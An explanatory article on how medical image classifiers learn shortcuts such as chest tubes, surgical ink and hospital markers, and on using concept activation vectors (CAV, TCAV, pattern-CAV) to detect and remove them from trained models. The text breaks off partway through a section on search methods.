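# Removing spurious concepts from medical imaging models with concept vectors

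## What does it mean for a medical image classifier to use a shortcut?

A medical image classifier takes an image, such as an X-ray, a photograph of a mole or a slide of stained tissue, and outputs a probability that the patient has a certain disease. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Developers train a network on many thousands of images labeled with diagnoses, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels. The network can learn any pattern that improves the match, including patterns unrelated to the disease, such as the ruler that dermatologists lay beside suspicious moles or the general look of images from a hospital that treats sicker patients. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. A shortcut visible in the image, like the ruler, is an artifact. Concept vectors are directions in a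 network's internal activity that represent such features, and they can be used to suppress a shortcut in an already trained model.

The best-known example comes from chest X-rays. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, or drain, which shows up on every X-ray taken while it is in place. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no tube. The radiologist then checked all the pneumothoraces in the test set for a tube and found one in 80% of them.

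The usual metric for such a model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a tube and 0.77 for cases without one.

A model can score well just by detecting tubes, without any information about the lung. If 80% of the positive images and 5% of the negative ones contain a tube, a program that detects only tubes has an AUROC of (1 + 0.80 − 0.05) / 2, or about 0.87, counting ties as half. The 5% is an assumption, and at 25% the AUROC drops to about 0.78. Tubes are also easy to detect. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, a paper on AI coding agents that build medical models, describes a tube detector (2026) that reached 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy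 after 30 minutes of training on a single graphics card.

This shortcut is a clinical problem because the tube marks patients who have already been treated. A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually benign after treatment. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018) describes automatic detection as a way to move urgent X-rays up a long worklist so that treatment starts sooner. The network did well on the treated patients, who no longer need to be found.

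Other groups have found the same pattern. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, saw performance drop on ChestX-ray14 and a second collection, CheXpert, when they excluded images with tubes. Newer models may have the same problem. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied a model pretrained on X-rays and their written reports, and measured an AUROC of 0.840 on images with tubes and 0.812 on images without. This small gap doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the tube group included patients without pneumothorax, so a tube could not distinguish patients with pneumothorax from the others in that group. The tube labels for patients without pneumothorax also came from another classifier, and three of the five images the team inspected by eye had a tube despite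 being labelled as having none.

### Layers, activations and the head

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs new numbers. A layer's activations are the list of numbers it outputs for one image.

Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, write out the last steps for a typical X-ray network. The final image-processing layer yields a stack of small grids, called channels, and each channel records how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image. Call the value of channel *c* at position (*u*, *v*) $F_{u,v,c}$. The network averages each grid of *h* by *w* values into one number,

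$$g_c = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{u,v} F_{u,v,c}$$

and then computes a score for each diagnosis *k* as a weighted sum:

$$z_k = \sum_c g_c\, W_{c,k}$$

A last step converts the scores into probabilities. DenseNet-121, the network design used in most of the X-ray studies described here, has 1,024 of the averaged numbers.

The head is the part of the network after a chosen layer, and it turns that layer's activations into a diagnosis. If the chosen layer holds the averages, the head is little more than the weighted sum. Suppose a few of the 1,024 numbers go up when a tube is in the picture. Training will give them positive weights for pneumothorax, since that lowers the error on the training images. The formula treats a number that tracks a tube the same way as one that tracks the edge of a collapsed lung, and a single number may well track a bit of both.

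When a large pretrained model's activations are reused for other tasks, they are called an embedding. A hospital can take the embedding of each of its images and train only a small head on them, which takes little compute, but the head also receives any information the embeddings contain about tubes or scanners.

### Ink, hospitals and COVID-19

The tube evidence compares different patients. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) describes a better controlled experiment, which compared photographs of the same 130 skin lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without gentian violet, a surgical ink that clinicians often use to mark suspicious moles. The experiment tested a network on both sets of photographs. The network had been trained on more than 120,000 images and already had European approval as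 a medical device.

| Images | Melanomas caught (sensitivity) | Benign moles cleared (specificity) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms among the benign moles from 17 to 58. Since the lesions were the same, the ink is the only plausible cause. Winkler and colleagues suspected that inked melanomas had been common in the training images, though they could only infer this. The values in the AUROC column barely changed because AUROC measures ranking. Ink on every image raised the scores of moles and melanomas together, so their order mostly survived, but the device's alarm threshold no longer separated them well.

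A shortcut can also lead a classifier to miss a cancer. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) studied skin images from a widely used public archive. A coloured calibration patch appeared beside 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. When the team pasted patches into images of malignant lesions, the classifier labelled significantly more of them as benign.

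Hospital identity is harder to see than ink. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained pneumonia detectors on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. With a difference like that, a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient already reaches an AUROC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from the two combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where knowing the hospital is no help. At a third site, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so that figure is rough.)

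A separate network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field gave strong clues, but they were not necessary. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

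During the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups built detectors using positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. This was close to a worst case, because any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors using 408 positive images from scientific figures and websites, and negatives from the NIH collection. The detectors had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from Spain, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5.

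Heat maps of influential pixels highlighted image borders, arrows and the letters that mark left and right. DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters' effect by swapping them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, from practically zero to even odds. Random patches of the same size had much less effect. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of the detectors was probably "rare or nonexistent", so as far as anyone knows they did little harm.

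### Why the usual test misses the fault

All of these models had passed, or would have passed, the standard check, in which a developer shuffles the images, trains the model on perhaps four-fifths of them and reports its score on the rest. This catches a model that has memorised its training images but not one that uses a shortcut, because a random split carries the same bias into both parts (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*). If 80% of the pneumothoraces in the training images have a tube, so will about 80% of those in the test images, and relying on the tube will raise the model's score on both.

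Choosing a model by its score on new patients from the training hospitals can favor the one that does worse elsewhere. Zech and colleagues assembled artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the overall pneumonia rate fixed at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the first score rose to 0.899 and the second fell to 0.641.

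One way to expose a shortcut is to hide the part of the image that matters. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blanked out regions of X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and found that models trained on whole images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs showing. Some of that performance is legitimate, since an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung can be visible outside the mask. Pneumonia is harder to explain this way, yet models trained with the whole rectangle around the lungs blanked out still scored at least 0.74 for it.

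A more targeted method, and the most important one for judging corrections, compares the model's scores on a clean test set without the artifact and a biased version with the artifact inserted into images of every class. A model that ignores the artifact scores the same on both.

### What different shortcuts demand of a correction

Tubes, rulers, ink and text marks are local objects. A person can see whether one is in an image and point to it, so it is fairly easy to collect images with and without the object, or to paste it in. Cropping is sometimes enough to remove the object, as it was for the ink, but cropping out a tube that lies across the lung also removes part of the lung.

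Brightness, contrast, sharpness and tissue stain colour affect every pixel, so they can't be cropped out, and they vary by degree. They may also go unrecorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) stresses that clinical records omit many of the signal-level differences that degrade performance. Image-wide shortcuts may also appear in different layers of the network from localized ones. Pedersen and colleagues found patterns consistent with tubes in later layers and with scanner noise in earlier ones, though their scanner evidence was thin, with only four pneumothorax cases from one of the two machines. If this difference holds up, the right layer to correct will depend on the shortcut.

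Site and scanner traces combine local marks, such as text, with differences that affect the whole image. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that the emergency department and the wards used machines from different makers, and that one maker's images had inverted colours and a distinct style of text. A network distinguished the two departments without error. Removing the text would have left the inversion, and correcting that too would still have left any other differences between the machines. Correcting one visible cue may therefore not stop a classifier from identifying the site.

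Patient attributes such as age and sex differ from artifacts because they can be related to the real risk of disease, but they can also be correlated with artifacts. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced much of a known gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection to chest tubes, which were not equally common in the two sexes. The gap was no longer significant once chest tubes were balanced between the sexes, so removing "sex" from that model would have targeted the wrong concept.

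### Why correct a finished model

The obvious way to fix a shortcut is to train on better data. Nauta and colleagues painted skin over the coloured patches and retrained their classifier on the cleaned images. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, used annotations inside the X-rays during training to reduce the bias from chest tubes. This is probably the better approach when the training images are available and the shortcut is easy to mark. Computing time is not a good reason to avoid it for models of this size, since DeGrave and colleagues needed only about five hours on ordinary graphics cards to train each of theirs.

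Data are the main obstacle to retraining a model without the shortcut. A hospital that buys a model seldom has the images it was trained on. Cases that would break the link between the shortcut and the disease, such as untreated pneumothoraces, are naturally scarce. New data can also bring new shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues tried a second training set with positives and negatives from the same Spanish region, expecting fewer shortcuts, but the AUROC still fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on outside images. And when many tasks share one large model's embedding, retraining that model to remove one artifact changes the embedding for all of them.

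A correction to a trained model is useful only if it meets three conditions. It must leave little residual bias, meaning that the model's output hardly changes when someone adds or removes the artifact. It must also preserve accuracy on images that never had the artifact, because a change that makes the model less sensitive to tubes may also make it less sensitive to signs of a collapsed lung. Finally, both results must hold on an external test set, meaning images from a hospital or device that was not used in the training or the correction.

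A model that passes the external test still needs the artifact test, because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks reached an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher on outside images. A COVID-19 detector could therefore rely on either feature and keep part of its score at a new hospital. Chest tubes are used everywhere, so a model that detects them could do well at many hospitals and still, as Zech and colleagues warned, miss the patient who arrives in the emergency department without one.

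## How is a concept such as a ruler turned into a direction inside the network?

A layer's activations for an image can be treated as the coordinates of a point. In the averaged layer of DenseNet-121, the point lies in a space of 1,024 dimensions. If photographs with a ruler tend to lie to one side of photographs without one, some direction in that space leads from "no ruler" to "ruler". A concept activation vector (CAV) is an estimate of that direction, made from images with and without the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs, and most later methods change only one or two steps of its procedure.

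The method assumes that a ruler shifts the activations in roughly the same direction whatever else is in the image. This is probably a fair approximation for many concepts, though researchers still debate how general it is. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026) compared ways of estimating concept activation vectors (CAVs) from the embeddings of three large pretrained image models, using datasets that included images of skin lesions. Some of the linear methods separated images with and without a concept as well as the nonlinear methods did.

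### The recipe

1. Collect a set of images that show the concept, such as 50 skin photographs with a ruler, and a set that do not. They need not come from the model's training data, so a hospital that bought the model can use its own.
2. Run each image through the network as far as the chosen layer and record its activations, **a**.
3. Fit a linear classifier that tells the two sets of activations apart. It computes a weighted sum, **w** · **a** + *b*, and answers "ruler" when the result is positive. The usual choices are logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as it can from the nearest images on both sides.
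4. Take the weights **w** and divide them by their length. The result is the CAV, **v**. It is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the ruler side.

None of these steps changes the network.

### The TCAV score

A CAV for rulers shows that the activations carry information about rulers, but the head may ignore that information. Kim and colleagues therefore added a test of whether the head uses it, called testing with CAVs (TCAV). Let $h_k(\mathbf{a})$ be the score that the head gives to diagnosis *k*. The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for an image *x*, is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along the CAV:

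$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(\mathbf{a}(x) + \epsilon \mathbf{v}) - h_k(\mathbf{a}(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(\mathbf{a}(x)) \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

The TCAV score is the share of images in a set *X* for which this sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

Kim and colleagues took *X* to be the images of class *k*, while some later work uses the images that contain the concept. A TCAV score near 1 means that moving toward "ruler" nearly always raises the model's melanoma score, and one near 0 means that it nearly always lowers that score. A TCAV score of 0.5 means there is no consistent effect. The distance from 0.5, ΔTCAV = |TCAV − 0.5|, runs from 0 (no consistent effect) to 0.5 (an effect in the same direction on every image).

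The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity, so a tiny effect that always has the same sign gets the same score as a large one. When the head is just a weighted sum, like the last step of the X-ray networks described earlier, the sensitivity is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

Any two sets of images will produce some CAV, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues refitted each one, typically 500 times, with a new random set of negative images each time. They kept a CAV only if a t-test showed that its TCAV scores differed reliably from 0.5.

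They also tested the method on networks whose behavior they could check. They printed captions on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, so that a network could learn to rely on the word "cab" instead of the car. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to measure how much each one relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. When fifty people looked at heat maps of influential pixels for the same networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

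One medical example was a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For mild disease (grade 1), the TCAV score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This is consistent with the network often grading mild cases as moderate.

### Why a classifier's weights can point the wrong way

The classifier in step 3 is trained only to separate the two sets. The direction that separates them best often differs from the direction in which a ruler moves the activations.

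A layer with only two activations is enough to show this. Let *t* be 1 if a ruler is present and 0 if not, and let *η* be the darkness of the lesion, which in this example is independent of *t*. Suppose the activations are

$$\mathbf{a} = (2t + \eta,\ \eta)$$

Adding a ruler raises the first activation by 2 and doesn't change the second, so the concept's true direction is (1, 0). But the first activation alone is a poor ruler detector, because a dark lesion raises it too. A classifier can separate the two sets perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first, since (2*t* + *η*) − *η* = 2*t*. Its weights therefore point along (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the true direction. The second activation contains no information about rulers, and the classifier gives it a large weight only to cancel out the effect of darkness.

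The error matters for any use of the direction except detection. Suppose the head computes melanoma risk from the second activation alone, so a ruler has no effect on the diagnosis. The sensitivity along the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, is still −0.71 for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 0, and the model appears to treat rulers as strong evidence against melanoma. Moving activations along (1, −1) also changes the recorded darkness of the lesion, which is a problem for any correction that removes the direction.

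Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed a remedy that comes from brain imaging, where researchers had met the same problem when interpreting classifier weights. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. Their pattern-CAV reverses this and predicts each activation from the label, with a separate straight-line fit for each one. The slopes of those fits form the vector:

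$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\mathbf{a}, t)}{\text{Var}(t)}$$

For a yes/no concept this is just the difference between two averages. If a share *p* of the images have a ruler, then Var(*t*) = *p*(1 − *p*) and Cov(**a**, *t*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(**μ**₊ − **μ**₋), where **μ**₊ and **μ**₋ are the mean activations with and without a ruler. The *p*(1 − *p*) cancels and leaves **μ**₊ − **μ**₋. In the example, the means differ by 2 in the first activation and by 0 in the second, so the pattern-CAV is (2, 0), exactly the right direction. (The methods that the literature calls "difference of means" and "FastCAV" give this same direction.)

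Classifier weights also depend on the scale of the activations. If one activation is multiplied by 1,000, a ruler's effect on it becomes 1,000 times larger, and so does that activation's entry in the pattern-CAV. An unpenalized logistic regression instead divides the activation's weight by 1,000.

The pattern-CAV can also point the wrong way when *η* and *t* are not independent. Lesions with rulers are the more suspicious ones, so they may well be darker on average. If they are darker by 1 unit, the difference of means becomes (3, 1), which is 18 degrees off the ruler direction and includes some lesion darkness. The best protection is to take both sets of images from patients with the same diagnosis, and preferably from the same clinic. Such images can be hard to get, and someone has to label them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut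 Learning, Clever Hans*, concluded that the need for such labels hinders many correction methods in practice.

### How the two kinds of CAV compare in experiments

Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds on data where they knew the right answer. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, which contains 25,331 skin photographs. They also used 12,611 hand X-rays from a dataset for estimating children's bone age, and brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups. A third dataset contained computer-generated birds in 10 classes. Each class was defined by a single part, such as a certain yellow beak, and all other parts were random.

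The researchers could produce the same image with and without the concept, so they subtracted one set of activations from the other to get the true direction for that image. They compared the CAVs with this direction at all 13 convolutional (image-filtering) layers of VGG16, a standard network. On all three datasets, the pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights at every layer. As expected, the SVM was better at detecting whether the concept was present. Rescaling the activations first improved the classifiers' directions, but the pattern-CAV was still closer to the true one.

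In the bird experiment, the network has to use the class-defining part because nothing else predicts the class, so ΔTCAV should be 0.5. Pattern-CAVs gave 0.5 on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while CAVs from four types of linear classifier gave lower values on both. On ResNet-18, every method gave 0.5.

In the test closest to medical use, the team tried to correct the skin and bone age models by briefly retraining them with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV, then measured their accuracy on clean and biased test sets. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy with the artifact.

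| Network and artifact | Uncorrected | Corrected with SVM weights | Corrected with pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp (skin) | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 0.36 | 0.80 / 0.69 |
| VGG16, brightness (hand X-ray) | 0.78 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 0.84 / 0.54 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 0.76 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.87 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.61 |
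| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.79 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.61 |

The pattern-CAV gave higher accuracy on images with the artifact in five of the six rows. The gain was largest for the timestamp on VGG16, where the SVM's direction barely helped. But accuracy on clean images fell by 0.08 for ResNet-18 with the timestamp and by 0.05 for EfficientNet-B0 with brightness. For real band-aids in the skin photographs, the choice of CAV made little difference on ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, probably because the band-aids already had little effect on those networks.

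ΔTCAV was a poor guide to these results. For the timestamp on VGG16, it fell from 0.14 to 0.10 with either CAV, although one corrected model classified 36% of the timestamped images correctly and the other 69%. The team computed ΔTCAV along the true direction, so a bad CAV does not explain the mismatch. Inserting the artifact and measuring the change in accuracy is more informative.

Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the linear SVM, a classifier, was the best method overall at detecting concepts and at keeping the CAVs of different concepts apart, though removing its direction still did some harm on images without the concept. Pattern-CAVs tend to overlap more because they include whatever correlates with the concept. A classifier's weights are therefore better for detecting rulers in images, while the pattern-CAV is usually better for changing how the model responds to them, provided that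 the images with and without rulers differ in little else.

### Choosing the layer

Kim and colleagues measured how well a linear classifier could detect concepts at each layer of a network. Colours were easy to detect throughout, while objects and people became easier to detect in later layers. This suggests using a late layer for a ruler or chest tube, while the choice is more open for brightness or stain colour. Pahde and colleagues also found that corrections with the pattern-CAV worked best toward the end of VGG16.

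Detection accuracy alone is not enough to choose a layer. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) computed TCAV scores for the concept "dog" in a network that distinguishes 117 dog breeds. Most layers gave clearly raised scores for the breeds, but several late layers did not, even though concepts usually become easier to detect in later layers. It is safer to fit CAVs at several layers and compare their effects.

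### Pooling over image positions

Before its final averaging step, DenseNet-121 represents an image of the usual size as 1,024 channels, each a 7 by 7 grid, for a total of 50,176 numbers. Kim and colleagues flattened grids like these into one list, which gives each position in each channel its own weight in the CAV. The CAV can therefore treat a ruler on the left differently from one on the right, so it needs training examples of both.

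The alternative is to pool first, averaging each channel over its positions, and then fit the CAV to the 1,024 averages. A pattern-CAV comes out the same if it is fitted first and then averaged over positions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested CAVs with and without pooling on 148 everyday objects. Pooling raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.8% for classifier CAVs and from 80.4% to 82.3% for pattern-CAVs, with 49 times fewer weights to fit.

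Pooling suits rulers, which can appear anywhere in an image. It may be the wrong choice for an artifact that always appears in the same place, such as a timestamp or the dark corners that some skin cameras produce, because it discards the position that distinguishes the artifact.

### How many example images

Kim and colleagues got a sensible result for one class with 30 images per concept, taken from a search engine. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) worked out how much a CAV changes when the concept images stay fixed and a new random set of *N* negative images is drawn. The variance falls as 1/*N*, and their experiments on images, text and tables matched this. The difference of means was the most stable estimator for a given amount of computing.

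In practice, the images that show the concept are usually the limit. If they too are a random sample, of size *n*, the variance of a difference of means is

$$\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_+)}{n} + \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_-)}{N}$$

where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations within each set. With 30 ruler images and 10,000 others, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 30, and collecting more images without rulers will not reduce it. Zaigrajew and colleagues used 500 images of each kind where they had enough, after checking that their estimates had settled by then.

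Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as *N* grows, even though the CAV itself keeps getting steadier. They attribute this to some images having a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV flips the sensitivity's sign. They recommend using one large set of images to estimate a direction to correct, and averaging several smaller runs to get a TCAV score.

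### Different layers can disagree

More images reduce random error, but they do not help if the CAV represents the wrong concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined three ways this can happen. Much of their evidence comes from Elements, an artificial dataset of coloured and textured shapes, but they repeated the analysis on a melanoma classifier (AUROC 0.91) trained on ISIC 2019.

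The first problem is that CAVs for the same concept at two layers are not equivalent. If they were, adding each CAV to the activations at its own layer would have the same effect downstream. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this requires the layers in between to act as the sum of a linear function and a periodic function whose period is the earlier CAV, which is very unlikely in a real network. Even when they searched for the later-layer vector that best matched the earlier CAV, a mismatch remained.

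TCAV scores from different layers can contradict each other. In a network trained on everyday photographs, the direction of the effect differed substantially between layers for 14% of the combinations of concept and class. In Elements, the figure was 23%. In the melanoma classifier, the result for one layer suggested that a ruler raised the malignancy score, while the result for a later layer suggested that a ruler lowered it. The two CAVs' accuracy at detecting rulers differed by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to trust either layer over the other.

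Researchers can check the score by computing it at several layers. If the scores disagree, a more direct test is to paste rulers into images and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### A CAV can include other concepts

Nicolson and colleagues made a version of the Elements dataset in which the only red shapes were triangles, and trained a network to find striped triangles. The network made no errors on the 2,374 test images that contained one, so it was probably not relying on colour. Yet the TCAV score for "red" was high, because the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become similar and the score for one reflected the effect of the other. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. A ruler CAV entangled with irregular lesion borders would likewise give a high score even if the network ignored rulers, and removing it would remove some real evidence of cancer.

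The choice of negative images can cause a similar problem. For each concept, the melanoma study used 70 images from a separate dermatology collection. CAVs for possible artifacts (rulers, dark corners and dark borders) detected their concepts with 80–90% accuracy. CAVs for medical signs reached only 50–65% when the negatives were random images, where guessing gives 50%. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign raised this to 60–75%, but it also produced odd directions. The CAV for regular blood vessel patterns was now most similar to the CAV for irregular ones, probably because both used the same negative images and so partly pointed away from whatever those images had in common.

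To check for entanglement, one can compute the cosine similarity between the artifact's CAV and the CAVs of real diagnostic signs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A high value suggests entanglement, but a low one is only weak evidence against it when the CAVs for the diagnostic signs are as poor as these were. It also helps to refit the artifact's CAV with a different set of negatives and see whether its direction changes.

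### A CAV can depend on position

If all the example images have the ruler on the left, a CAV fitted to flattened activations may represent "ruler on the left". Nicolson and colleagues check for this by computing the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to each grid position. A map of these lengths shows which parts of the image the CAV depends on.

For dark borders in skin images, the map was strong along the top edge and weak elsewhere, so the CAV probably represented borders at other edges poorly. Randomly flipping the example images before refitting improved the accuracy of all the artifact CAVs, although the map for dark borders stayed lopsided. Flipping is worth doing by default for any artifact that can appear on either side. Pooling avoids the problem altogether but has the drawback described above.

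### An accurate probe can be tracking something else

Researchers often judge a CAV by how accurately its classifier, or probe, detects the concept in new images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that this accuracy can be weak evidence that the CAV represents the concept itself. They trained a probe to detect a concept such as horses, ran it on photographs without horses, and collected 50 that it wrongly labelled "horse". They then trained a second probe using those 50 as its examples of horses. Because none of its training photographs contained a horse, the second probe could only learn things that go along with horses, such as pasture.

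Over the 148 objects, the second kind of probe detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for ordinary probes. The directions from the two kinds of probe had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room. Much of what an ordinary probe learns is therefore probably context.

When a second experiment replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, the accuracy of classifier CAVs fell from 83% to 55%, and that of pattern-CAVs from 80% to 54%, both barely better than guessing. The edited images looked artificial, which may explain part of the drop, and none of them were medical. A ruler on skin has less background around it than a horse in a field, but clinics differ in their cameras, lighting and patients, so a "ruler" CAV could easily include the look of the clinics that use rulers.

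Adding more images of the same sort does little to improve a pattern-CAV. In the same study, classifier CAVs kept improving as the number of examples rose from 10 to 250, while pattern-CAVs hardly changed. This is because a pattern-CAV relies on averages. If 99 of 100 ruler photographs come from one clinic, the one exception barely moves the mean. Balancing the clinics between the two sets is more useful than enlarging both.

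Two checks help here. The first is to test the CAV on images that break the usual link, such as images with rulers from a clinic that seldom uses them and images without rulers from a clinic that often does. The second is to map where in the image the evidence for the concept comes from. At each grid position, one multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the CAV and adds the results. For a ruler CAV, the values should be highest on the ruler. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found with such maps that their CAV for "building" relied heavily on the upper corners of the picture, probably as a sign of open sky. The map doesn't help with brightness or stain, which have no location.

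Matched pairs avoid most of this trouble when an artifact is easy to insert. In the example with rulers and darkness, photographing the same lesion with and without a ruler gives activations that differ by exactly (2, 0), however dark the lesion is and however often rulers accompany dark lesions. Averaging the differences over many such pairs gives a pattern-CAV in which the patient, the clinic and the disease cancel out. However, a pasted ruler may not affect the network in the same way as a real one. Comparing this CAV with one fitted to real photographs gives some indication, though the two could also differ because of context in the real photographs.

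## How are shortcuts found, and how are the affected images labelled?

To fit a CAV for rulers, someone must first suspect that rulers matter and then collect images that show them, and both steps are difficult. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) count only 260 images labelled with a ruler and 184 with a band-aid among the 25,331 in ISIC 2019. A person looking through the dataset at random would see about a hundred images for each one labelled with a ruler, and would have no reason to look for an artifact that nobody had thought of.

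Corrections also differ in the labels they need. The ClArC family, which works with CAVs, needs one yes-or-no label per image. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to certain pixels, so it needs a mask that outlines the artifact in every affected image. Masks take longer to produce than yes-or-no labels, and they can't be drawn for a change in brightness, which has no outline.

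*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) tested a procedure that produces both kinds of label with less manual work. The procedure searches the model for odd behavior, fits a first CAV to a few affected images from that search, and uses the CAV to find the other affected images.

### Two ways to search

Most of the search methods use relevance scores, which estimate how much one pixel, or one activation inside the network, contributed to the model's score for a diagnosis in one image. The usual method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and divides the model's score among the activations of each earlier layer in turn, down to the pixels. A tube can produce a high activation just by being in the picture, but its relevance is high only if it counted toward the diagnosis.

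The relevance scores for one diagnosis can be arranged in a table with a row for each image and a column for each neuron (here, one of the numbers in a layer's pooled activations). One search strategy compares the rows to find odd groups of images, because images with similar rows are classified for similar reasons. The other compares the columns to find odd neurons, because neurons with similar columns contribute to the diagnosis in the same images.

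*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). The method computes a heat map of pixel relevance for every image, measures the distance between each pair of heat maps and groups the similar ones. A person then looks at a few images from each group. This showed that a classifier of everyday photographs relied on a source tag in pictures of horses. It also revealed an artifact of the image padding used in training, which the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. The analysis should cover one class at a time, because otherwise the groups may just match the classes.

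Two heat maps look alike only if the important pixels are in roughly the same place, but a ruler can be anywhere in an image. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which introduced ClArC, therefore extended SpRAy to relevance scores inside the network, where position matters less. It also ranked the classes by how cleanly their groups separate, so that a person checking hundreds of classes knows which to check first.

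Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), from *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023), look for common strategies as well as rare ones. For each class *k*, PCX fits a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the rows **ν** of the table:

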